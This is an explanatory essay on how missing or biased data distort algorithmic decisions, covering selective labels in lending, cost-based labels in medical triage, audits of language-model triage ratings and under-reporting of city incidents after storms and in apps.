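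### Lenient and strict lenders

Sometimes chance determines who judges an application. Suppose a bank randomly sends 100 similar applicants to a strict loan officer and another 100 to a lenient one. The strict officer approves 50, of whom 5 default, and the lenient officer approves 70, of whom 11 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the 20 extra loans produced 6 extra defaults, a default rate of 30%.

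Economists call the assignment of officers an *instrument* because it changes who gets a loan without changing how risky the applicants are. It reveals the risk of applicants whom only one officer would approve, but it reveals much less about the 30 whom both would refuse. Of the lenient officer's 100 applicants, 11 defaulted and 30 have unknown outcomes, so the overall default rate could be anywhere from 11% to 41%.

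Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when an instrument can give an exact answer. Their formula divides the difference in defaults by the difference in approvals, which here gives a default rate of 30% for all 100 applicants. The formula is correct only if people whose approval depends on the officer are, on average, as risky as everyone else with the same records. This is hard to believe because those people are borderline applicants, and Chen and colleagues call the assumption too strict. They also provide methods that use only the range.

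Blattner and Nelson used the timing of bank examinations as an instrument. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend in poorer areas, and banks tend to lend more there shortly before an examination. By comparing the extra loans with the extra defaults, Blattner and Nelson estimated default rates of 6.9% for borderline minority borrowers and 6.3% for other borderline borrowers. These similar rates are evidence against banks deliberately holding minority applicants to a higher standard. But they cover only applicants near the cut-off, and a bank can apply the same standard to everyone while noisy scores keep many good applicants below the cut-off.

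### Lending to a few applicants in order to learn

A lender can also approve some applicants it would normally reject and observe whether they repay. If it chooses them at random from all the applicants it would reject, it needs no assumption about δ, because every kind of rejected applicant has some chance of being observed.

Lending to rejected applicants to learn how many would repay costs the lender money when they default. Suppose a lender gives $1,000 loans to 400 randomly chosen rejected applicants, earns $100 on each loan repaid and loses $600 on each default. If 30% default, the lender has a net loss of $44,000 and learns the group's default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. That loss is modest for a large lender that may have been refusing thousands of good customers, but heavy for a small lender.

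Exploratory lending can be cheaper if the lender avoids the riskiest applicants. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes approving a few applicants who score below the usual cut-off but above a lower floor. In its mathematical model, a lender that never explores can settle on a cut-off that is too high. The floor limits losses, but the lender still learns nothing about people below it.

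Experimental loans can also harm the borrowers they are meant to help. Someone who defaults may end up with a worse credit record than if the lender had refused the loan. This harm may be large even when the bank loses little money, unless the lender offers small loans or forgives some of the debt.

### How a refusal keeps a file thin

A refused applicant does not open an account, so their file gains no record of repayment. The next lender sees the same thin file and has the same reason to refuse. Blattner and Nelson call this possibility "credit score hysteresis", borrowing economists' term for unemployment that outlasts its original cause. They found that thin files lead to less accurate scores and fewer approvals, but they did not follow people through repeated refusals.

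Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, simulated the whole lending cycle. Each applicant has a score from 1 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater chance of repayment. A borrower's score rises by one after repayment and falls by one after default, while a refused applicant's score doesn't change. The lender breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying.

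An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would gain 0.4 points on average from each loan (0.7 − 0.3). But the lender expects to lose money on that loan and refuses, so the score never rises. The same is true of anyone whose chance of repaying is between 50% and 80%.

The simulation compared two groups, with starting scores drawn from real credit data. It measured unfairness as the gap between the groups' approval rates among people who would have repaid. An algorithm that sought only profit produced a gap of 0.38. Three algorithms designed to limit unfairness produced similar gaps, from 0.30 to 0.41, because they could calculate the gap only for people they had approved. The approval rate among those people is 100% in both groups, so these algorithms always measured a gap of zero.

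Predicting whether rejected applicants would have repaid does not fully solve the problem. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the predictor's errors affect each group in proportion to how often the lender rejects its members. Suppose a predictor understates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 points in both groups, and the lender rejects 65% of one group and 50% of the other. The estimated repayment rate is then 6.5 points too low for the first group and 5 points too low for the second, which puts the estimated gap between them off by 1.5 points.

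Their own algorithm also approves more uncertain applicants, which gives it better evidence about the people it would otherwise reject. It reduced the true gap to 0.03, but the lender's gain was about 60% smaller. The lender started with 1,000 units of money and held about 1,625 on average under the profit-seeking algorithm, compared with 1,246 under the fairer one. These figures depend on the simulation's simple rules and high break-even point, and a real lender's costs could be quite different.

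In practice, a lender's model can change how applicants behave as well as whose repayment the lender observes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes both effects in its mathematical model. Because of these effects, retraining on the latest approved borrowers may not correct earlier mistakes. Bücker cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with reject inference could raise accuracy while recall collapsed.

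### Data from outside the credit file

To assess people with thin files, lenders could use *alternative data*, which are records that credit bureaus do not normally hold. One example is cash-flow data, which show the money going in and out of a bank account. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), by the American nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, tested data of this kind. FinRegLab built several models from credit bureau and bank account records and compared their predictions with how people repaid accounts they opened in 2018 and 2019.

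FinRegLab found that a machine learning model using both kinds of data predicted repayment best, overall and within every subgroup. It would also approve the most people, overall and in most subgroups, at most levels of acceptable risk. Machine learning with bureau data alone generally came second. This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson, because a better algorithm can improve predictions for every group without closing the gap between them.

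In a separate study of more than 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders, FinRegLab (2025) found that cash-flow data were particularly helpful for judging young companies, which have had little time to build a credit history.

Both studies measured repayment among people or firms that some lender had already approved. They are good evidence that bank records help rank borrowers, but weaker evidence about applicants whom every lender refused. FinRegLab states that lenders could expand access without increasing their default risk, but this assumes that newly approved people would repay like existing borrowers with similar records. Cash-flow data also cannot help people without bank accounts.

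*AI-BAAM* (2025), a Malaysian study of credit scoring from small firms' bank statements, trained a model on approved applicants and then used it to score 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, which the study takes as a sign that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The model's ratings match the earlier decisions, which would also happen if both were wrong in the same way.

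### Whose interests a credit model serves

A commercial lender usually exists to make money for its owners, unlike a cash transfer programme, which exists for the poor. Applicants the lender refuses are part of its target population, because its decisions apply to them, but they are not necessarily its intended beneficiaries.

The lender's and the applicant's interests align in some cases. If someone would repay but has too thin a file to prove it, the lender loses a profitable customer and the applicant loses a loan, so better information would help both. A person who is very likely to default may also be better off without the loan. Their interests conflict when, for example, an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying could gain from a loan on which the lender expects to lose money. No improvement in accuracy would persuade a profit-seeking lender to approve that loan, so someone would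 have to subsidise or require it.

American law does impose such a duty on banks. The Community Reinvestment Act directs regulators to encourage banks to "help meet credit needs of all segments of their local communities", so underserved residents are intended beneficiaries whatever a bank's own aims. Banks lend more just before examinations, which suggests that they regard some of these loans as a cost. Examiners also judge compliance by the amount of lending and not by the interest rates, so a bank could satisfy them with loans that do borrowers little good.

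## Medical triage and labels that record care received instead of need

Much of what a hospital records about its patients is the care they received, such as visits, tests and insurance payments. A model trained to predict these records will underestimate the illness of patients who get little treatment. This is *label bias*, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one that matters.

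### A programme for the sickest patients

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used example at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients.

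The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Its inputs included diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th percentile.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

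Both results hold because Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, as well as distrust and discrimination. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

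### Need multiplied by access

A simple formula captures the problem:

label = need × access.

Here, need means the cost of fully treating a patient's illnesses, and access means the share of that care the patient receives. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care next year. One gets all of it. The other lives far from a clinic, can't easily take time off work and gets 80%. Their labels are $10,000 and $8,000. If an algorithm predicts both labels perfectly and the programme takes everyone above $9,000, only the first patient gets a place. To qualify, the second would have to need more than $11,250 of care ($9,000 / 0.8), which is 25% more than a patient with full access would.

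The hospital's figures roughly fit this formula. Care for Black patients cost an average of $8,442 a year. Care for equally ill White patients cost $1,801 more, or about $10,240, so Black patients' access was about 82% of White patients'. The formula implies that Black patients had to be about 21% sicker to get the same score, and at the cut-off they had 26% more illnesses. The match is approximate because costs do not rise in strict proportion to the number of illnesses. Black patients also had a different mix of costs, with less specialist care and more emergency visits and dialysis.

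Better prediction would not have helped, since an algorithm that forecast every bill exactly would have reproduced the difference in access exactly.

### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the bias to estimate how many patients it affected. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

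That simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of data with different labels. None of the three models below used race, and the figures describe the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
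|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group, although that share was still well below 46.5%. The resulting group accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending, which is a drawback for the hospital because these programmes exist partly to save money.

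The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

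### When more predictors make decisions worse

Developers usually assume that extra predictors can only help, because a model can ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can fail when the label is biased. Let Y be true need, Y′ the recorded label, X the predictors already in the model and Z a possible addition. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, adding Z makes predictions of true need worse whenever

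Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs on average, or the first is zero.

Among people who match on the other predictors, Z is associated with a higher label but lower need, or with a lower label but higher need.

This can easily happen in medicine. Suppose two patients each have four recorded illnesses. One lives near a hospital, where doctors have found 80% of the patient's illnesses, so the real number is five. The other lives far away, where doctors have found only half, so the real number is eight. Next year the nearby patient will get treatment for all four recorded illnesses and the distant one for three. Among patients with the same recorded illnesses, living near a hospital therefore predicts higher spending but less illness. A model that predicts spending will be more accurate if it includes distance, but it will rank the nearby patient above the distant one, who is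 sicker.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which imitates the real patient records to protect privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 predictors covering current health, past costs and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic illnesses the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

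If the label differs from need only by random noise, adding predictors generally helps, as the usual advice says. But it is hard to tell whether this is the case, because the sign of Cov(Y, Z | X) depends on true need, which developers normally cannot observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring true need for a small group of patients, too few to train a model on but enough to compare sets of predictors. Without those measurements, developers have to rely on what they know about how patients get care, and be wary of predictors such as past spending that have no direct bearing on illness.

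### Patients nobody tested

A test result is a more direct measure of disease than a bill, but only patients whom a doctor has tested have one. This is the selective labels problem again, with doctors in place of loan officers. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, address it by modelling the disease and the decision to test together:

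risk = Xβ + Z

chance of a test rises with α × risk + XΔ

X is what the records contain, and β is how strongly each item affects risk. Z stands for things a doctor may notice but not record, such as how ill someone looks. α measures how closely testing follows risk. Δ is everything else that affects testing, such as screening rules or unequal access.

Many combinations of these values fit the same records, so Balachandar and colleagues add two pieces of outside knowledge. The *prevalence constraint* uses public health statistics to fix the share of the whole population that has the disease. The *expertise constraint* assumes that some characteristics affect testing only by affecting risk. For example, a doctor would not order a cancer test because of a patient's height unless height affected the risk of cancer.

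Balachandar and colleagues applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those tested, or about 1.5% of all the women. If nothing were known about the untested women, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%. Based on published cancer statistics, the researchers set it at 2%, which implies that about 1% of the untested women had the disease.

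Without this number, the model's estimate of risk rose and then fell as women got older, although cancer risk is known to keep rising. Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so younger women who get tested have unusually high risk for their age. Constraining the model with the number stopped it from assuming that untested younger women had similarly high risk.

Some of the untested women attended a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the results. Among these women, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of estimated risk were diagnosed with cancer in the later period, compared with 1.6% of those in the lowest fifth. The AUC was 0.63, which is modest but similar to that of established breast cancer models. Women who came back may differ from those who did not.

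Knowing how common a disease is limits estimates of how many cases were missed, but it doesn't show which patients had them. Cancer statistics also count only diagnosed cancers, so they may be too low for groups that doctors seldom test. Balachandar and colleagues estimated that Black and Asian women were tested less than their risk warranted, but the data included too few of these women to rule out chance.

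### Hospital alerts in Brazil

Gaps in medical records can affect *triage*, the sorting of patients by urgency. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm that gives emergency patients priority for a bed if their files show serious past illness, such as heart failure. A patient treated for heart failure at another hospital may have no code for it in this hospital's system. The algorithm can't distinguish that patient from one who has never had heart failure, so it assigns a lower priority. Poorer patients are more likely to receive care at several institutions.

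Robot Laura, a system used in about 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics, alerts staff when a patient already on the ward is likely to deteriorate. It uses five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours, along with age, sex, location in the hospital and length of stay. Its developers trained it on about 121,000 stays to predict death in hospital. Death is easy to record, but it depends on care as well as on how ill the patient is, so a patient whom staff saved from a crisis gets the same label as one who was never in danger.

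The Inter-American Development Bank (BID in Portuguese) commissioned the firm Eticas to audit Laura. BID's *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021) covers 2,874 records from the system. Laura predicted that 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women would die, but 17.4% of men and 12.3% of women did. This overprediction kept the number of deaths it failed to predict low.

| Group | Deaths | Deaths missed | Share missed | Alerts | Alerts followed by death |
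|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 28 | 67.9% |
| Women 18–39 | 12 | 1 | 8.3% | 28 | 39.3% |
| Men 40–59 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 102 | 56.9% |
| Women 40–59 | 52 | 4 | 7.7% | 114 | 42.1% |
| Men 60 and over | 155 | 9 | 5.8% | 290 | 50.3% |
| Women 60 and over | 122 | 6 | 4.9% | 256 | 45.3% |

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a review of Eticas's work, reports that Laura most often underestimates risk for younger women. The audit recommended warning hospital staff about this.

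The evidence for that is weak. Laura missed one of the 12 deaths among women under 40 and four of the 52 among women aged 40 to 59. If it missed deaths in every group at its overall rate of 5.5%, it would miss at least one of the 12 about half the time, and at least four of the 52 nearly a third of the time. A low share of correct alerts means more false alarms, but the audit also treats the low share for young women as a sign that their risk was underestimated. Laura predicted 28 deaths among the women under 40, and 12 occurred.

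The audit does not settle on a cause for the uneven misses. It suggests at one point that the small number of patients under 40 might explain their higher miss rate. But the records contained more women than men in both younger age groups, including 606 women aged 40 to 59, and BID accepts that this casts doubt on an explanation based on patient numbers. A group's size in the audited records may also differ from its size in the training data, which came from six hospitals.

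### Language models that rate urgency

Some hospitals are testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help with emergency triage. Researchers often audit these models by changing a patient's social details while keeping the medical facts the same.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department. The descriptions in each pair had the same symptoms, vital signs and medications but differed in gender and first name. Five models rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

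The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for the steadiest model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and in 43.8% for the least steady, Nemotron-3-Super. Nemotron's changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, but DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man. The ratio for Gemini-3-Flash was 1.34. These models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

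Removing the name, age and gender reduced the changes in Gemini's ratings to 0.5% of pairs, close to the 0.4% that changed when it rated the same description again. For DeepSeek, removing all three made the errors even, but restoring age alone made them uneven again, with a ratio of 1.25. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with the hospital's ratings.

Young and Matthews also describe a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which a language model gave lower severity scores about 2.1% more often when the patient was presented as female.

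Bias is harder to judge for social circumstances than for gender. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), one model lowered the urgency of 14.5% of cases and raised it for 1.7% when the patient lived in a high-income neighbourhood. When the patient lived in a low-income area, it lowered the urgency of 3.1% and raised it for 8.5%. This could be a stereotype, or it could be reasonable, because poverty makes some conditions more dangerous. The study concludes that clinicians need to review such cases.

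Changing a patient's details tests whether a model is consistent, but not whether its rating matches the patient's need. To test that, researchers must compare ratings with an outcome, and the available outcomes again record care received. Young and Matthews used hospital admission. By this measure, DeepSeek was about equally well calibrated for men and women, even though it rated women as less urgent in the paired test. But doctors decide whom to admit, and if they had admitted too few women, a model that underrated women could still look well calibrated, as the cost algorithm did for Black patients.

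The Boston descriptions also left out patients who gave up waiting before anyone saw them, because those patients had no triage assessment. If a nurse failed to record a symptom, it is missing from both versions of the pair.

### If every health label is imperfect

Every alternative to cost has faults too, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single precise way to measure health. Even their count of chronic illnesses comes from diagnoses, which require a visit to a doctor, and Black patients in their sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients. If this left more of Black patients' illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the measured gap. The programme is also based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from it, which may not hold for every illness.

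Return visits to hospital are another common label. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, tested several models on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. The models missed a larger share of the White patients who came back within 30 days, and gave more false alarms for Black patients. The extra false alarms could favour Black patients by bringing them more help, but they could also include patients who needed to return and could not. Wang and colleagues warn that such error rates may reflect gaps in care as well as faults in the model.

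Still, some imperfect labels are much worse than others. In the hospital's data, predicting illness instead of cost raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 26.7%, while the models' ability to predict other outcomes changed much less. A developer who considers only how easy a label is to predict may choose badly. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a Latin American child welfare system whose developers tested five possible labels. They chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families because it was the easiest to predict, not because it was closest to the harm they wanted to prevent. This label treated children whose cases never reached the agency as unharmed.

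Comparing several labels is useful when they fail for different reasons. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings don't depend on what an insurer paid, so their agreement with the illness counts makes it much less likely that the gap came from how doctors record diagnoses. But these readings also exist only for patients whom someone has measured. A hospital could address this by examining a random sample of the people it is responsible for, including those who rarely visit. This would measure need regardless of who sought care, though some examinations would find nothing.

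Such a sample would still come from the hospital's list. All the patients in the care management study were insured and registered for primary care, so changing the label would not have given a score to someone who was neither.

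## Crisis response and data that depend on people reporting

A hospital at least has a list of its patients. After a storm, a city has no list of the people who need help, and it learns about most of them only when someone gets in touch. An area that sends few reports may have few problems, or it may have few people able to report them. This ambiguity is the source of *reporting bias*, and a simple product describes it:

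reported incidents = incidents × chance that someone reports an incident.

Suppose a storm brings down trees in two neighbourhoods. Residents of Riverside report 80 fallen trees and residents of Hillside report 20. There are at least three possible explanations for Hillside's figure.

| Account of Hillside | Fallen trees | Chance of a report | Trees reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little damage, good reporting | 25 | 80% | 20 |
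| More damage, patchy reporting | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Heavy damage, poor reporting | 200 | 10% | 20 |

A city that divides its crews by the number of reports will send Riverside four times as many as Hillside in every case. If the last row is true and Riverside's residents reported everything, Hillside has two and a half times as much damage as Riverside.

The city knows less than a lender does about what its data leaves out. A lender knows how many applicants it rejected, so it can put an upper limit on the defaults it never saw. Nobody has counted Hillside's unreported trees, so 20 is a minimum with no useful maximum. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves that the number of reported incidents cannot separate the two factors, however long a city counts.

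### Potholes in Boston

In the early 2010s Boston developed Street Bump, an app that detects rough roads. A driver leaves a phone in the car, the phone's motion sensor registers each jolt, and the app sends the location to the city. Drivers do not have to decide to report anything, which removes one source of bias, but they still need a car and a smartphone with the app. Education Week (2013) reported that the researcher Kate Crawford had criticised the project because smartphones were more common in the wealthier parts of Boston.

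Accounts of what happened next conflict. In April 2014 John Podesta, who was leading a White House review of big data, said the app had ended up "systematically directing city services to wealthier neighbourhoods", according to TechCentral.ie. The review's own report, published a month later (White House, 2014), says the team noticed the risk before launch. The city first gave the app to its road inspectors, who cover all districts equally, and later added data from the public. This account came from the app's former project manager, so it is not independent, but it is more detailed than Podesta's remark and probably closer to the truth.

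Street Bump also revealed a bias in what people report. Residents complained mostly about potholes, but the app found sunken manhole covers four times as often as potholes, according to the City of Boston's *Street Bump* page. The Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, puts potholes at 8% of the bumps detected and sunken covers and similar castings at 35%. The city and the utility companies then repaired 1,250 of the worst covers.

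When reporting gets easier, the number of reports can rise much faster than the number of problems. Boston relaunched its general complaints app in 2015. Requests from Jamaica Plain, a relatively young and well-educated neighbourhood, rose by 234.5%, compared with 82.3% across the city, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*. Street conditions in Jamaica Plain are unlikely to have worsened that much faster than in the rest of the city.

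The same article compares residents' reports with a scan by a camera vehicle that drove every street in the neighbourhood and found 4,856 pavement defects. Of 1,000 sampled reports, only 79 were within 50 metres of a defect in the scan. The comparison is too loose to be strong evidence that residents and cameras notice different things. The reports covered 14 years and included many complaints about parking and rubbish, while the scan was a snapshot that would miss any pothole already filled. The article also reports that 99% of the scanned defects had no matching report. That figure seems to be based on the same sample of 1,000 out of 187,408 reports, and if so, it is far too high.

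### Tweets after Hurricane Sandy

Disasters can make reporting bias worse by destroying the means of reporting. People sent more than 20 million tweets about Hurricane Sandy between 27 October and 1 November 2012. Crawford points out in *The Hidden Biases in Big Data* that more of them came from Manhattan than from anywhere else, and very few came from harder-hit places such as Breezy Point, Coney Island and Rockaway. Blackouts there drained batteries and cut mobile coverage.

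In such places the number of incidents rises while the chance that each one is reported falls. If a district has 100 damaged homes and half of those households post about the damage, rescuers see 50 posts. If another district has 500 damaged homes but only 5% of those households can post, rescuers see 25.

Crawford's essay compares total numbers of tweets, which would tend to be high in Manhattan anyway because it has many residents and Twitter users. The data look more reliable in a more careful comparison. Science News' *A storm of tweets followed Superstorm Sandy's path* describes a study of 50 American cities, in which people tweeted more about the storm the closer their city was to its path. Using federal damage records, the researchers also found that areas with more tweets per person tended to have suffered more damage per person.

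Tweets carried information about damage, but a relationship that holds on average across a region can fail in a few places that have lost power, where rescuers may be needed most.

### Whose phones counted in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials used smartphone location data to see where people were gathering. One popular source, used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several city governments, was the company SafeGraph. It collected locations from about 47 million devices through apps whose users had agreed to share their location, and published the number of visits to each of more than 6 million places, such as shops, parks and churches.

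Checking them is hard because nobody keeps a true count of visits to most places. Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, found an exception in polling stations. Election officials record who votes in person and where, and the voter files also give each voter's age and race. The researchers matched 539,607 voters in North Carolina's 2018 election to 558 polling places in SafeGraph's data. They estimated each place's normal traffic from the days before and after the election, subtracted it from the election-day figure, and divided the rest by the number of voters:

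coverage = (devices on election day − normal devices) / voters.

Coverage was lower at polling places with more voters over 65 and at those with more non-white voters. The correlations were weak (−0.14 and −0.11), but stronger than almost all those the researchers found when they repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays. They then imagined officials handing out masks in proportion to recorded visits.

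| Polling places | Share by phone data | Share by actual voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

The places that lost most served two groups at high risk from the virus.

SafeGraph had published its own check, which found the data well balanced. The company estimated where each device's owner lived and assumed that owners matched the make-up of their neighbourhood. If a quarter of a neighbourhood's residents were over 65, it counted a quarter of the devices there as belonging to people over 65, even if few older residents had a smartphone. The check therefore could not detect the gap that Coston and colleagues found.

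Their audit covers only one state and excludes schools, where normal traffic varied too much to estimate. It describes places, so it does not prove that older individuals were less likely to appear in the data. It also provides no direct evidence about people who did not vote. Even people whose phones are in a dataset may not have equal weight in it. Den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara studied phone location data from ten large American cities and found that data points can be spread more unequally among users than wealth is.

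From December 2020, the federal government used Tiberius, a system built by the software company Palantir, to divide vaccine doses among the states and other jurisdictions. Tiberius allotted doses in proportion to each jurisdiction's adult population, using figures from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau runs this survey continuously, contacting randomly chosen addresses rather than waiting for people to come forward. But it scales the results to population estimates that start from the last census, so people the census missed can be missing from the allocation.

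Suppose two states each have a million adults, but the official figures are 990,000 and 950,000. If the government divides 194,000 doses in proportion to those figures, the first state will get 99,000 and the second 95,000, about 4% less. That error is small compared with the 37% shortfall in the phone data. But a headcount measures only how many adults live in a state, and a state with more elderly residents or a worse outbreak may need more doses per adult.

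### What repeat reports reveal

Cities can check residents' reports against an independent record. Liu and colleagues cite a Kansas City study that compared pothole complaints with visual inspections of the roads and found that low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report bad streets. Such records are expensive, and few cities have them for every kind of problem. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only the reports, as long as the city notes which ones concern the same incident.

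The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there. From then until an inspector arrives, any further reports show how quickly people in that neighbourhood report a tree that certainly exists:

reporting rate = repeat reports / total time between first reports and inspections.

The count has to leave out the first report. A tree enters the data only when someone reports it, so including that report would make every neighbourhood look quicker to report than it is. The period over which reports are counted also has to start at the first report, because nobody knows when the tree fell.

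Suppose Riverside's 80 reported trees waited a total of 400 days for inspection and drew 160 repeat reports, while Hillside's 20 trees waited a total of 100 days and drew 10. Riverside's rate is 0.4 reports per tree per day, so a fallen tree there goes unreported for 2.5 days on average (1 / 0.4). Hillside's rate is 0.1, so a fallen tree there goes unreported for 10 days on average.

To estimate how many trees went unreported, the city also needs to know how long a fallen tree would lie there if nobody called. If neighbours clear it after 10 days, the chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−rate × 10), or 98% in Riverside and 63% in Hillside. Dividing the reported trees by these chances then gives about 81 fallen trees in Riverside, where 80 were reported, and about 32 in Hillside, where 20 were. Riverside has roughly two and a half times as many fallen trees as Hillside, although it reported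 four times as many.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers sent to the city's parks department between 2017 and 2020. After cleaning, the data covered 81,638 incidents. The model allowed the reporting rate to vary with the type of problem, the tree's condition and the risk an inspector assigned, so that it compared reporting rates for similar incidents.

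| Problem | Average wait for a first report, Manhattan | Average wait for a first report, Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a pavement or sewer | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Reporting speed differed more between smaller areas, with residents of downtown Manhattan reporting about three times as fast as those in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. The number of incidents reported per tree was, if anything, slightly lower where reporting was faster, so a city that took many reports as a sign of good reporting would have been wrong.

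Slow reporting was only part of the problem. The most dangerous incidents took about 2 days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, including the department's own delays. Residents of the Bronx reported problems fairly quickly, but the city was slow to fix them.

On 4 August 2020, the day Tropical Storm Isaias struck, the department received 15,266 requests, compared with about 200 on a normal day. Because most of the reported damage happened at a known time, the researchers could compare the model's predicted reporting delays with the real ones. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For individual incidents, it was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at identifying which areas and types of problem are reported slowly than at estimating when a particular tree fell.

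The method also assumes that people report independently, which is reasonable for a tree in a public street but not for bedbugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. The model also treats about two-thirds of incidents as unable to get a second report, perhaps because someone made a personal request or officials had marked the tree as reported. If some of those trees were just hard to notice, the true delays are longer than the estimates. Comparisons between areas are probably safer, since Liu and colleagues got similar results without this assumption.

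The calculation leaves out incidents that nobody reports, which is its most serious limit. The storm test also used only incidents that someone reported within ten days. An area with no reports has no repeat reports to count. The most detailed version of the model handles such areas by using data from neighbouring ones, which works only if people there behave alike. If residents of a housing estate distrust the city, the model could still produce a reassuring estimate for the estate based on reports from the surrounding streets.

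### Sorting housing complaints

New York researchers have since tried to build reporting rates into a system that decides which complaints get attention. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to sort complaints to the city's Department of Buildings, about problems such as boilers, heating and lifts, into categories such as "inspect now" and "defer". The agents learned by trial and error from a numerical reward, which included a penalty for treating richer and poorer neighbourhoods unequally. With the penalty, one type of agent came close to treating income groups equally, but processed about 4–7% fewer complaints.

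It is unclear whether "equal" here means equal per incident or equal per complaint. Aldridge and colleagues planned to measure treatment per estimated incident, using repeat reports to correct for neighbourhoods that complain less. But they describe this correction both as a step before each round of training and as the most important addition still to make. If the result does not include it, the system treats neighbourhoods equally per complaint, and people who don't complain gain nothing.

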